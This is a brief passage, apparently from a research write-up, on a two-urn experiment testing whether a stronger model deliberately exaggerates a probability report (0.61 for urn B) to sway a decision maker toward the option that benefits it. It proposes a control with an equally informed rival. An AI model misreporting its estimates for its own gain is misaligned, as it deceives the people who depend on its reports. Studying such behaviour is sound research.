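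When urn B has 50 black balls, the stronger model earns nothing if both models are honest, because the decision maker draws from urn A. If it reports 0.61 for urn B, its expected gain is about 0.028. When urn B has 10 black balls, the same report has an expected loss of about 0.22. A model that steers for accuracy should therefore exaggerate only in the first case, while an optimistic or careless one should have no reason to treat the cases differently. Repeating the test with a rival that knows both urns would show whether equal knowledge removes the behaviour.
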